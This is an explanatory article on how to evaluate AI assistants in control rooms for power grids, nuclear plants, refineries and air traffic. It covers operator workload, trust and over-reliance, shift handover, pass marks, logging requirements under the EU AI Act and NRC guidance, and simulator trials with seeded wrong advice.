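# Evaluating AI assistants in control rooms: workload, interruptions, trust, shift handover and continuity

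## Control rooms, crews and the AI assistants they now use

In a control room, a few operators run a system that is too large or too dangerous to operate up close, such as a power grid, a nuclear plant, a refinery or a stretch of airspace. Screens show them the state of the system, and alarms tell them when part of it leaves its normal range. They respond by switching equipment, changing settings or giving instructions by radio and telephone, and someone is on duty at all times. In the 2020s, the companies that own these rooms have begun to add AI assistants, which use machine learning or a language model to filter, explain, recommend, summarise or act for the operators. Evaluating such an assistant means finding out how it affects the operators and their work, including how busy they are, what they notice, whether they follow the software when they should, and how much information reaches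 the next shift.

### The room and its crews

Most hours in a control room are quiet, but operators still have work to do. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* divides a grid operator's work into next-day scheduling, dispatch during the day (telling power stations how much to produce) and emergency operation. In the first two, operators compare forecasts with actual demand, simulate the loss of a line, and decide which equipment may go out of service for repair. The repair decisions alone are a large job at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which oversees reliability for much of the western United States. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (2026) reports more than 500 new requests a day there to take generators out of service and another 200 for transmission equipment, with roughly 3,000 outages active at any moment.

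A storm or an equipment failure changes the job within minutes. Kroposki gives 1,000 alarms an hour as the load an assistant would have to handle. *Machine Learning Pipelines for Intelligent Alarm Management in Power Systems* (Mitrentsis, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that even on ordinary days, some European grid operators record hundreds of thousands of events, many of which need no action. Nobody reads that many events line by line. Experienced operators look for a familiar pattern, recall a similar case, check their idea with a study or a simulation, and then give the order, a process psychologists call recognition-primed decision-making. It works worst when the situation has no precedent, as in Texas on 15 February 2021, when record cold pushed demand to 69 gigawatts, above the 67 gigawatts that counted as an extreme winter peak.

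A crew is the group of people who do this work together during one shift. A nuclear crew typically has a supervisor, one or more reactor operators, an operator for the turbine side, and colleagues out in the plant who open valves and read local gauges. A grid control room has separate desks for transmission and for balancing supply with demand. In a refinery, one "board operator" may run a whole process unit from a console, with field operators outside. In air traffic control, one controller often talks to the aircraft while another plans ahead and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. Shifts usually last eight or twelve hours, and several crews rotate through days, nights, rest and training. With twelve-hour shifts, if one crew finds a fault on Monday morning and another repairs it on Wednesday morning, the crew has changed four times.

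### What the assistants do

AI assistants differ in what they give the crew, and so in how an error would look from the operator's chair.

| Kind of assistant | What the crew receives | How an error can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Filters alarms | A shorter or reordered alarm list | The alarm that mattered is absent from the list |
| Diagnoses or predicts | A probable cause, or a warning of what is coming | The wrong cause fits most of the symptoms |
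| Recommends actions | One proposed action, or several options | The action breaks a limit on which the software has no data |
| Answers questions | A summary of procedures, often with citations | The answer comes from the wrong procedure |
| Writes logs and reports | A draft to read, correct or sign | An open problem is missing from a fluent text |
| Acts on its own | A plant that has already changed | Nobody was looking when it happened |

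Among the uses of AI assistants in control rooms, question answering has progressed furthest. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across 15 US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba, built an assistant that answers questions about operating guides and procedures. According to Parran's *Building Trust in LLMs*, it did so because new operators take a long time to become proficient and veterans take their knowledge with them when they leave. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool — with Nvidia backing* (2026) reported in August that Atomic Canyon and several industry groups were making a document assistant called NIVA available to the whole US nuclear fleet. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes a six-month pilot before the launch, with Constellation, the operator of 21 reactors, among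 the early users. NIVA searches regulations, industry guidance and records of past events. A troubleshooting assistant, which would come much closer to diagnosis, was still in development.

The closest well-documented case of an assistant that writes for a control room is CAISO's. It reviews more than 500 next-day outage requests each night in under eight minutes and writes a report for the human reviewers, who make the final decisions. This account comes from Khuhro, a senior vice-president at OATI, the company that built the tool. An outside report, Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, describes the previous stage, when operators tested each of the four software agents separately because CAISO did not want to release the whole system before checking its accuracy. Khuhro calls the result AI in a live control room, which is somewhat generous, since most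 of the work it speeds up is preparation that has to be complete before an outage reaches the real-time desk. A report on tomorrow's outages is also easier to write than a shift log, which has to record what people did and why.

Most alarm assistants are still being demonstrated or trialled. Idaho National Laboratory built an early nuclear prototype that separated expected from unexpected alarms on a simulated reactor. In March, EPRI (2026), the US electricity industry's research institute, demonstrated aLLarMa, which lets operators ask about alarms in plain English. It responds with a table, a network diagram and an explanation, which is longer for novices and shorter for experts. Its designers keep the operational data separate from the language model and say this eliminates hallucinations, or content invented by the model. The public demonstration covered a single substation, which is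 not enough to establish that claim.

The fullest public record of a trial comes from a TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, where Honeywell's assistant was tested on a coker, a unit that uses heat to crack heavy oil into lighter products. Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* (2025) reported that the assistant had forecast five events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reported that by June 2026 it was predicting dips in steam pressure 10 to 18 minutes ahead, and that operators had acted on at least two of the warnings. Two is a small number for about a year of use, but it shows that the warnings reached people in time to matter, which few other trials can document. The same project also offers guidance, based on past events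 and responses, on alarms from more than 300 measurement points, but this is still being evaluated. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes PRO-AID, a research tool from Argonne National Laboratory that diagnoses faults. Physics-based models find the fault, and a language model with restricted outputs explains it to the operators.

Grid control rooms have begun to use tools that recommend actions, but usually indirectly. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a survey by Great Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, looked at software that proposes how to reroute power by switching lines and substations. It found such tools partly developed and in operation at 13 transmission operators, but only in test environments or as limited control-room support. Usually a support team runs the software and advises the operators manually. Only a handful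 of these companies use machine learning, so fewer than 13 have AI assistants. One such assistant is GridOptions at the grid operator TenneT, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room.

Software that acts on its own is already in use, but in a limited setting. Yokogawa (2023), a maker of control systems, announced that the Japanese chemical company ENEOS Materials had adopted its controller after it had run a distillation column for almost a year. The controller uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to increase a reward. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes the controller as still in use, on a part of the plant that had been difficult to automate. Yokogawa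 is the main source for this record and also sponsored the trade-press account, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026).

By late 2026, crews can search documents with AI in regular service, but most AI help with live disturbances is still on trial. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support grid operators in real time. According to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), uneven output and the lack of an audit trail are holding utilities back. One expert in that article doubted that most utilities could reconstruct what an AI system had read and done.

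### Inside and outside the control loop

The pattern of deployment is easier to understand using the idea of a control loop. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), written at the Halden project in Norway, a long-running centre for research on nuclear operators, defines the loop as everything that directly influences the state of the plant in real time. Simple automatic controllers, such as one that holds the water level in a tank, form its core. Safety systems around them shut the plant down if something goes wrong. The full loop also includes the operators, who watch through their displays and can intervene. Maintenance planning, design and the study of past events are outside the loop.

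For software at the core, engineers can limit the inputs and outputs, test it for exactly that use, and rely on the safety systems to handle failures. The ENEOS column is a good example. Outside the loop, users have time to check what they get. An assistant that advises operators during a disturbance has neither protection, because the range of situations is open and the user is in a hurry. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that participants in a regulatory exercise of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency favoured a substitute for high-stakes decisions, in which rule-based checks or physics models back up the AI output.

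The boundary can also move without any change to the software. Bye points out that a tool for searching past events falls inside the loop once somebody uses it to advise operators online. Similarly, a document assistant is outside the loop when an engineer asks it about a pump procedure during routine work, but it moves inside when an operator asks the same question while the pump is failing. The evaluator has to test it for that operator.

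### Why accuracy tests are not enough

Developers normally test the software by itself. Argonne National Laboratory ran GridMind, an assistant for grid analysis, on standard models of power grids with several language models. It rated GridMind for accuracy, speed and reliability, and the assistant did well. At MISO, Parran presents five measures under the heading of trust: whether the facts in an answer are true, whether the citations support it, whether it addresses the question, whether the search found the right passages, and whether it found enough of them. None of the five covers what an operator did after reading the answer.

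These tests are necessary because operators have no reason to rely on an assistant that gets simple questions wrong. But the Port Arthur trial shows that a single accuracy figure is not enough to judge whether a model is useful. Two of its models reached about 75% accuracy. One forecast when coke would have to be cleared from the heater tubes, over a cycle of about a month. Its output agreed with operators' experience, and the team saw strong potential in it. The other forecast the level in the coking drums. Control Global reports that the team dropped this model because the decision to switch drums also depended on conditions outside it.

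The accuracy required varies just as much. Bye notes that AI engineers may be content with 94% correct answers, whereas nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. If 1,000 alarms came in an hour, a filter that sorted 94% of them correctly would get 60 wrong. Whether this is tolerable depends on which alarms it missorts and whether the crew can still see them.

The same assistant can therefore help one crew and harm another. In a hypothetical example, two crews each face 100 decisions and would each get four wrong without help. Both then use an assistant that is right 94 times, so a test of the software alone would give the same 94% score in both rooms. The first crew follows every recommendation and makes six bad decisions, two more than before. The second crew checks the recommendations, corrects five of the six errors, and wrongly rejects one good recommendation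 for a worse option. It makes two bad decisions, two fewer than before.

Real crews differ in ways that produce this sort of gap. At Port Arthur, the alarm guidance helped new operators most, because experienced operators can often predict an alarm from the state of the process. New operators are presumably also the least able to tell when a past case does not apply. No published result from the trial separates the two effects.

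### Trust, reliance and the lessons of earlier automation

Engineers and users mean different things by trust, which Bye treats as a source of confusion. When engineers say a system can be trusted, they usually mean that its answers are good. This is better called *trustworthiness*, which is how well the assistant performs regardless of what anyone believes about it. *Trust* is an operator's attitude, the expectation that the assistant will help in an uncertain situation. Users can trust a system even if its answers are wrong, or distrust it even if it is always right. By this distinction, MISO's five measures of trust are measures of trustworthiness.

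The third concept, *reliance*, is whether the operator follows, checks, changes or rejects the output. Reliance can differ from trust. An operator who seriously doubts a recommendation may follow it anyway because three other alarms need attention. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. The absence of both is a sign of calibrated trust.

Researchers had described both failures long before language models. In *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished use, where people switch automation on and off as they see fit, from misuse, where they rely on it too much and stop monitoring properly, and disuse, where they neglect it. False alarms often cause disuse, because after enough of them people ignore the warning or disable it. The fourth term, abuse, refers to designers and managers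 automating a task without due regard for how this affects the people who do the remaining work. Abuse matters to an evaluator because it makes designers and managers partly to blame when operators rely on automation badly.

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. People are poor at monitoring because their attention fades when almost nothing happens. Taking over demands more skill than routine work, but manual skill decays without practice, and an operator who has not been controlling the process lacks a current picture of it. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they gained from manual control, which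 their successors will never have acquired. Bye raises the same worry about AI, asking whether people who have only ever monitored and reviewed will be able to intervene.

*Workload* is the share of an operator's mental capacity that current tasks take up. *Situation awareness* is knowing the state of the system, what that state means and how it is likely to change. An assistant that summarises forty alarms can reduce workload but also weaken situation awareness, because the operator no longer reads each alarm. It may not reduce workload at all if checking the summary takes as long as reading the alarms.

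### Two meanings of handover, and one system

Control-room staff and automation researchers use "handover" to mean different events. In a *transfer of control*, a task passes between the assistant and the operator, in either direction, as when a controller reaches the limit of its range and the operator has to take back control of the column. This may take only seconds. In a *shift handover*, the outgoing crew passes responsibility and knowledge to the incoming crew through a log, a conversation and often a walk along the panels. An assistant can do well at the first and badly at the second, for example if it returns control smoothly at four in the morning but leaves the episode out of the shift briefing at six.

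That example involves software, two crews, a rule about what belongs in the log, and a manager who decided how long the crews may overlap. An evaluation that treats people, tools, rules and organisation as one system is usually called *socio-technical*. The framework of Leyli-abadi and colleagues takes this approach to power grids, railways and air traffic. It combines the operator, the assistant, the interface between them, the monitoring of the AI and a compliance officer in a single design. They found that the decisions and the criteria for judging an assistant were much alike across the three sectors, but the consequences of a decision were specific to each. An evaluator on a power grid can therefore borrow methods from air traffic control with some confidence, but has to work out the consequences of a wrong decision for the grid itself.

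## Setting the questions, the baseline and the pass marks

Much of an evaluation has to happen before crews start using the assistant. After a month of use, nobody can measure how the control room ran without it, and once the results are in, everyone involved has a reason to prefer one pass mark to another. So the evaluator first watches the work and lists the tasks that will change, then writes down claims that could prove false, records a baseline, and settles the pass marks and the decision rule with the managers.

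*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) reported that no standard protocol existed for testing such assistants. It suggested testing them on increasingly difficult tasks and checking whether operators relied on them too much or lost skills. Evaluation frameworks have appeared since, but evaluators still have to set the pass marks for their own control room.

### An invented control room

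The arithmetic here uses an invented control room that runs a regional power grid. It has six crews of three operators and two 12-hour shifts a day. Its assistant gives 40 recommendations a shift, such as which line to switch or which generator to call on, and 5% of them are wrong.

That makes two wrong recommendations a shift, four a day and 1,460 a year. Each crew works every third day on average, so in 30 days it receives about 400 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. The operators see 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, so they get much more practice in agreeing with the assistant than in disagreeing.

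### Observing the work and listing the tasks

Evaluators usually start from the written procedures because these are easy to get, but the procedures cover only part of the work. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026) describes task analysis as identifying what operators must perceive, decide and do. Much of this is not written down, so someone has to observe the control room, including at night, at weekends and at shift changes. If no disturbance happens during the visits, the crew can replay a past one in a simulator.

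In the invented room, for example, the observer notices that operators phone the neighbouring control room before they open a line, although the procedure requires a call only afterwards. On these calls they sometimes learn of a repair that is missing from the data. If an assistant's recommendations looked complete, operators might think the early call unnecessary and stop making it, and the room would lose this unrecognised check on the data.

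With these notes, the evaluator can list the tasks that the assistant takes over, the tasks it shares with the crew, and the tasks it creates. People tend to forget the last group. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) includes several examples. It describes a planned assistant for the people at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, who look after one part of the ALICE detector around the clock. Under the plan, experts label every document that the assistant may search, give it a period of validity, and retire it when a newer procedure replaces it. Operators rate each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. In a later phase, they also review and confirm each command that the assistant proposes. These steps are sensible, but they are new work that somebody has to do during a shift or between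 shifts.

In the invented control room, checking a recommendation takes two minutes, so checking 40 per shift adds 80 minutes of work. The assistant reduces the operators' workload only if it saves them more than 80 minutes on other tasks.

### From promises to claims

A useful claim about an assistant names the people, the situation, the measure and the comparison, so that a trial could show it to be false. A vendor's claim that "the assistant reduces workload" is compatible with almost any result, because it doesn't say whose workload, when, or compared with what. Claims about feared harms, such as "operators may become complacent", are just as hard to refute unless they are equally specific.

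The list for the invented control room might look like this. A *goal* is a benefit that would justify the assistant, and a *limit* is a harm that would rule it out. A *seeded error* is a wrong output that the evaluator deliberately puts into a trial.

| Promise or fear | Claim that could prove false | Pass mark (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster decisions | After a line fails, crews take the first correct action sooner | Goal: median time at least 20% below baseline |
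| Less workload | Workload during disturbances falls, with the checking of advice included | Goal: below baseline |
| Crews follow wrong advice | Crews reject seeded errors in the simulator | Limit: at least 90% rejected |
| Worse decisions overall | Serious wrong decisions become no more frequent | Limit: no more than at baseline |
| The next crew knows less | The incoming crew can name the open problems | Limit: no fewer than at baseline |

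### Recording the baseline

For the baseline, the evaluator takes the same measures before installation, in the same way as afterwards. In the invented room, six weeks cover 84 shifts, or 14 for each crew. That is enough to compare each crew with itself before and after installation, which matters because crews differ in experience and habits. The evaluator also records the number of faults, the weather and the demand, so that the change from a quiet spring to a stormy autumn isn't mistaken for an effect of the assistant.

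Mermer and colleagues plan questionnaires before and after the assistant is introduced, which gives them a baseline for perceived workload and time pressure. They would also compare how long operators take to diagnose faults in incidents handled with and without the assistant. This comparison is weaker if operators choose when to use the assistant, because it will look slow if they use it mainly for hard faults and fast if they use it mainly for familiar ones.

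A baseline for over-reliance is hard to measure because crews have no AI advice to reject before installation. The evaluator can instead use a simulator to give crews wrong suggestions from sources they already use, such as a colleague or a conventional planning tool, and count how many they catch. The baseline for serious wrong decisions also requires simulated cases, because six weeks of normal operation may not include any such decisions.

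### Pass marks and the decision rule

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) assesses AI agents with the regulator-certified simulator curriculum that trainee controllers have to pass, and expert instructors take part in the evaluation. The pass marks existed before the software, so nobody could adjust them to suit it. However, the curriculum tests whoever does the controller's job, so a pass would not show how well a controller works with an assistant.

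Most control rooms have no such exam for an assistant, so they have to derive the pass marks from the baseline and the consequences of failure. If crews in the invented room reject 90% of wrong recommendations, they still follow 146 wrong ones a year. Before paying for a trial, managers should calculate this number and, if it alarms them, demand a higher rejection rate or a more accurate assistant.

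The decision rule then sets what happens after each result. In the invented room, if any limit fails, the assistant stays out of service, however good the other results are. If all limits hold and the crews reach at least one goal, it goes into service. If there are too few data to show whether a limit holds, the trial is extended once, for a period set in advance by the rule. The document is dated and names the person who decides, who does not work for the vendor.

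A single score that adds up points for speed and safety, which many managers would prefer, can rise even as safety gets worse if speed has enough weight. Suppose a redesign of the invented assistant saves one minute per recommendation, but crews now reject only 80% of the wrong ones. The change saves the control room 487 hours a year, but it also doubles the number of wrong recommendations that crews follow, to 292.

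The gain and the loss may have the same cause. Checking takes time and effort, so an operator who stops checking works faster and feels less burdened. In that case, the saved minutes are part of the evidence that something has gone wrong, so it makes no sense to count them as offsetting the loss. Saving a minute on a quiet afternoon also does little for people who lose power after a bad switching order.

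A serious objection to strict limits is that they can exclude an assistant that prevents more errors than it causes. Suppose crews without help get three of these 40 decisions wrong. With the assistant, they follow all its correct advice but reject only one of its two wrong recommendations. They fall far short of the 90% limit, but the grid is better off because they make one bad decision instead of three.

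But this holds only while the assistant is wrong 5% of the time. In a disturbance unlike anything in its training data, it might be wrong 20% of the time, or eight times a shift. A crew that catches half of these errors makes four bad decisions, while a crew that catches 90% makes fewer than one on average. The limit on rejection protects against conditions that nobody tested, but managers who adopt it should know that it may also keep out software that would help on ordinary days.

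### What existing frameworks offer

The most complete framework comes from nuclear power. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use NUREG-0711, last revised in 2012, to review how a plant's designers have dealt with human factors. It covers twelve activities: programme management, a review of operating experience, the allocation of functions between people and machines, task analysis, staffing, important human actions, interface design, procedures, training, validation, implementation and the monitoring of performance in service. Validation includes integrated system validation, which tests the crew, displays and procedures together in realistic scenarios.

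The NRC wrote this guidance for large conventional reactors, and it would overwhelm a small project. The NRC's newer *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) shows how to scale down a review systematically. Reviewers describe the facility and how people will run it, identify the aspects that may need review, select the design activities that matter for those aspects, choose the standards to apply, and assemble the plan. They select aspects based on importance for risk and safety, and on uncertainty, for example where there is little operating experience. Uncertainty will nearly always be enough reason to include an AI assistant.

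Under the guidance, the reviewer should check that an applicant's methods were sound even if the applicant has concluded that no human action is important for safety. This instruction carries over especially well to AI assistants. Vendors often say that the operator always has the final word, and an evaluator can ask how they know that operators will have the time and information to decide.

AI4REALNET, an EU research project on power grids, railways and air traffic that runs until March 2027, is much closer to AI assistants. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the EU's own account of the project, describes a protocol with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. Software agents simulate cyberattacks and failures, and the indicators include how well the system recovers. Separate protocols assess workload, trust and user experience. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* organises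 the work into two validation campaigns in simulated environments. In early 2026, the project's coordinator, Bessa, presented a plan in *AINETUS* to bring the software components together at the French grid operator RTE that April.

AI4REALNET's breadth makes it a good source of measures, but an evaluator who tests them all could mistake chance results for success. Suppose an assistant has no effect, and an evaluator tests 62 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. On average, about three will show a "significant" change, and the chance of at least one is 96%. Real indicators overlap, so the exact chance will differ, but an evaluator who borrows the list should still choose the few indicators that will determine success before the trial starts.

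The ALICE plan is the most modest of the three and the easiest to picture in use. For each indicator, Mermer and colleagues state which data they will collect and how they will display them. Only response time has a numerical target, and it is loosely defined as 95% of typical replies within "a few seconds". As it stands, the plan could produce a year of charts that give no basis for deciding whether to keep the assistant.

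### How a convenient indicator misleads

Mermer and colleagues intend to measure the reduction in workload by counting manual interventions per shift, which they hope will fall. The count is easy to collect because the control system already logs every command, but it is a poor measure of workload.

Suppose operators in the invented room issue 60 commands a shift before installation and 45 afterwards. If each command takes a minute, they save 15 minutes. But they also spend 80 minutes checking recommendations, which involves no commands, so their work grows by 65 minutes while the chart shows a 25% improvement. The count would also fall if the grid had fewer faults that month, or if one button replaced a series of commands, a change envisaged in the ALICE plan for later. Worst of all, it would fall if operators missed faults they used to act on.

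The count can still be useful alongside other measures. Mermer and colleagues would compare each command with the assistant's recommendations, which helps to show whether people act on the advice. A falling count would be much easier to interpret if evaluators also recorded the number of faults, the time spent on checking and a direct measure of workload.

Their measure of accuracy has a similar weakness. The operators rate the suggestions, and an operator who believed a wrong one will presumably rate it as correct. Over-reliance would therefore make the assistant appear more accurate. Someone who knows the right answers, for instance from a later investigation, has to rate at least a sample of the suggestions.

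*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes another measure, used in a simulated plant experiment, which scored participants by how closely their control actions matched the AI's suggestions. The researchers treated the suggestions as optimal and used a carefully controlled design to ensure that they were. In a working control room, where some suggestions may be wrong, the same score would mark operators down for rejecting them. In the invented room, an operator who follows all 40 recommendations would score 100%, while one who rejects only the two wrong ones would score 95%.

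### What regulators require in late 2026

The EU's AI Act explicitly addresses over-reliance, but the relevant rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and set new dates for the requirements on high-risk systems. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. A system already in service by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If an assistant already in service has its language model changed every few months, whether it comes under the rules will depend largely on which changes count as significant.

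Under the AI Act's human oversight rules, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act puts this awareness duty on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also argues that the duty is hard to enforce. An operator who understands automation bias can still follow a wrong recommendation late in a night shift, so a training certificate cannot replace a trial with seeded errors.

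The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the company that runs the control room to monitor the system, to suspend its use if the company has reason to think the system presents a risk, and to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Before using such a system, employers must also inform the affected workers and their representatives.

Whether a given assistant is high-risk is less certain. The Act covers AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. The 2026 amendment excludes software used solely for non-safety aspects of "user assistance" or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, reads the Commission's draft guidelines as keeping the high-risk class narrow, with several conditions that must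 all be met. But Cuatrecasas, another law firm, notes that under the same draft a human in the loop does not take a system out of that class. A tool that searches old reports may well fall outside it, while an alarm filter that could hide a dangerous fault is much more likely to fall within it.

In the United States, 10 CFR Part 53, which the NRC finalised in 2026, applies to applications for new nuclear plants that use this licensing route. Morrow and Hughes Green quote its requirement that the design reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles" wherever people's work supports safety or emergency functions. Applicants for an operating licence also need a concept of operations, an analysis of which functions fall to people and which to machines, and a staffing plan. The rule does not apply to a document assistant bought for the control room of an older plant licensed under earlier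 rules.

Air traffic control in Europe is regulated separately. The 2026 amendment changed EU aviation law so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes certain rules on AI safety components. In 2024 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance for machine-learning applications that assist people or work in a team with them. Its human-factors objectives cover explanations that users can act on, the division of tasks between person and software, and error handling. The guidance is not legally binding, but evaluators in any sector can use it as a reasonable list of questions.

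### What to log

Without a good log, nobody can later work out why a crew followed a bad recommendation. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*), and Article 26 requires the company to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Six months is too short for an evaluation that follows skills and routines for a year.

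*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that technical logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are insufficient, because many failures arise in how people and software divide roles, delegate, oversee and repair mistakes. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that oversight is shown by the named reviewer, that person's authority, the trigger for stepping in, the escalation route and the record of what happened, and not by an organisational chart.

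For each recommendation, the log should therefore cover both sides of the exchange.

| What to record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Data and documents the assistant used, with their versions | Was the advice reasonable, given the inputs? |
| Version and settings of the software | Did an update change its behaviour? |
| Exact text or display, and the time it appeared | What could the operator see at that moment? |
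| Whether the operator opened it, and what else they consulted | Did anyone check the advice? |
| Response (followed, changed, rejected or ignored) and a short reason | Was it reliance, or did the operator reach the same view independently? |
| Commands given, by whom, and what happened next | Did the response help or harm? |
| Open questions passed to the next crew | Did the problem survive the shift change? |

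All clocks have to agree, since a difference of 30 seconds can reverse the recorded order of advice and action. The reasons should take only a few seconds to enter, or operators will stop giving them during a disturbance, when they matter most.

A log of recommendations doesn't show when the assistant should have given advice but didn't. If an alarm filter hides an important alarm, there is no advice or response to record. The control room therefore also has to keep the complete, unfiltered alarm stream, so that someone can later compare what happened on the grid with what the crew saw. Crews should also know who may read the log and why. If they expect managers to use it against them, they will enter reasons that are safe to give, which may not be their real ones.

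## Designing trials that include wrong advice

A trial can show how crews handle wrong advice only if they receive some. Errors that the assistant makes on its own may take a long time to appear, and evaluators cannot control which ones occur or how dangerous they are. Evaluators therefore plant errors in settings where nobody can get hurt, and move towards the live control room in stages.

### From the desk to the live room

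| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk walkthrough | Operators go through screens and cases with the evaluator | Whether they understand the display and find what they need | What they do under time pressure |
| Part-task test | One person repeats one task on a simplified simulator | How often people catch a given kind of error | How colleagues, phone calls and other duties change that |
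| Full simulator | A whole crew handles realistic disturbances | Whether the crew catches wrong advice and keeps control | Habits that take months to form |
| Silent running | The assistant receives live data, but the crew doesn't see its output | How often, and in what way, it is wrong on real data | Anything about reliance |
| Limited live use | A few crews or tasks use it, with the old tools still at hand | Whether the benefits survive real work | How crews cope with rare events |

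The nuclear industry has usually validated control rooms with one large test near the end of the design. In NEA's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), the proceedings of an expert workshop, John O'Hara of Brookhaven National Laboratory describes validating in phases instead. Designers like this approach because they find problems while they can still fix them. But someone has to combine the results of the phases, and each phase needs its own validation objectives, or it becomes another round of design work. According to NEA's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019), many of the workshop's experts considered phased validation one of the most promising approaches.

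Silent running is worth starting early, although it looks like a late stage, because it gives the evaluator genuine errors to plant in the simulator. In the invented control room, 30 days of silent running would produce 2,400 recommendations, about 120 of them wrong. Experts can identify the wrong ones afterwards, when they know what happened on the grid.

The weakness of silent running is that nobody carries out the advice. If the assistant recommends opening a line and the crew leaves it closed, the record shows only what followed from leaving it closed. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial solution for air traffic control, a detailed simulation that replays recorded or live traffic from the London Area Control Centre. When an aircraft enters a sector under the AI agent's control, a model takes over and calculates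 how the aircraft would respond to the agent's instructions. Evaluators can then see the consequences of instructions that no real pilot received. The researchers still consider live use beyond the scope of their work because it would need much more validation and regulatory effort.

### Whole crews in a full simulator

Nuclear power has the most developed method for the full-simulator stage, *integrated system validation*, which tests crew, displays and procedures together. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) set it out for the NRC in *Integrated System Validation*, and the NRC now includes it in NUREG-0711. The NRC expects this validation for changes to an existing plant that alter operators' tasks or make them more demanding. Adding an assistant that gives advice during disturbances would almost certainly be such a change.

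Many of the rules concern who may take part. Participants must be the kind of people who will do the job, such as licensed operators, not instructors or engineers. The plant's owner should not use members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews known to be good. The people who run the test must never have worked on the design. Crews train until their performance stops improving, but they do not practise the test scenarios. A pilot test comes first, and its participants do not take part in the main test.

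For each scenario, the evaluator states in advance which measures decide whether the design passes and which only help explain the result. A pass mark can come from an engineering requirement, the performance of an existing system, a range of earlier systems, or expert judgement.

The simulator has to reproduce the whole room, including screens the scenario does not require, background noise and delays in the data. This matters especially for seeded errors, because the crew can work out where to look if only the relevant screens are shown.

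The NRC also warns that people behave differently in a test. Operators may try harder because someone is watching, or produce the result they think the testers want, and testers can give away answers without meaning to. In a trial with seeded errors, whoever talks to the crew should not know which recommendations are wrong. Conflicts between production and safety are harder to reproduce. A simulated power cut costs nobody any money, so operators can reject a profitable recommendation more easily than in real life.

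### Writing the scenarios

Scenarios should cover routine work, busy periods and rare events. The NRC's list includes equipment failures, night work, and sudden rises or drops in workload, such as a burst of alarms after a quiet hour. The NRC also warns against choosing too many scenarios that are likely to go well, are easy to stage, or match textbook cases. O'Hara recommends a closer look at *edge-centred testing*, which focuses on the demanding decisions where people and machine together are most likely to fail.

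An NRC example shows how plausible a wrong diagnosis can be. When a tube bursts in the steam generator of a pressurised water reactor, radiation on the secondary side of the plant normally reveals the leak. If the radiation monitors there have failed too, the operators see only slight changes in pressure and level, which other faults could also explain. An assistant that wrongly named one of those faults would be giving a diagnosis that fits everything on the screen.

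Trials need several kinds of advice, illustrated here for the invented control room.

| Advice | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Right and expected | Start a nearby generator to relieve an overloaded line | Follow it |
| Right but surprising | Open a healthy line, which sends power along a better route | Check it, then follow it |
| Wrong | Open a line although the parallel line is out for a repair that is missing from the data | Reject it |
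| Late | The right action for the grid as it was four minutes ago | Notice that it is out of date |
| Missing | No warning as a second line approaches its limit | Act on the ordinary displays |

Evaluators easily forget to include advice that is correct but surprising. Without it, a crew that rejects all unusual advice gets a perfect score, and evaluators cannot detect under-reliance.

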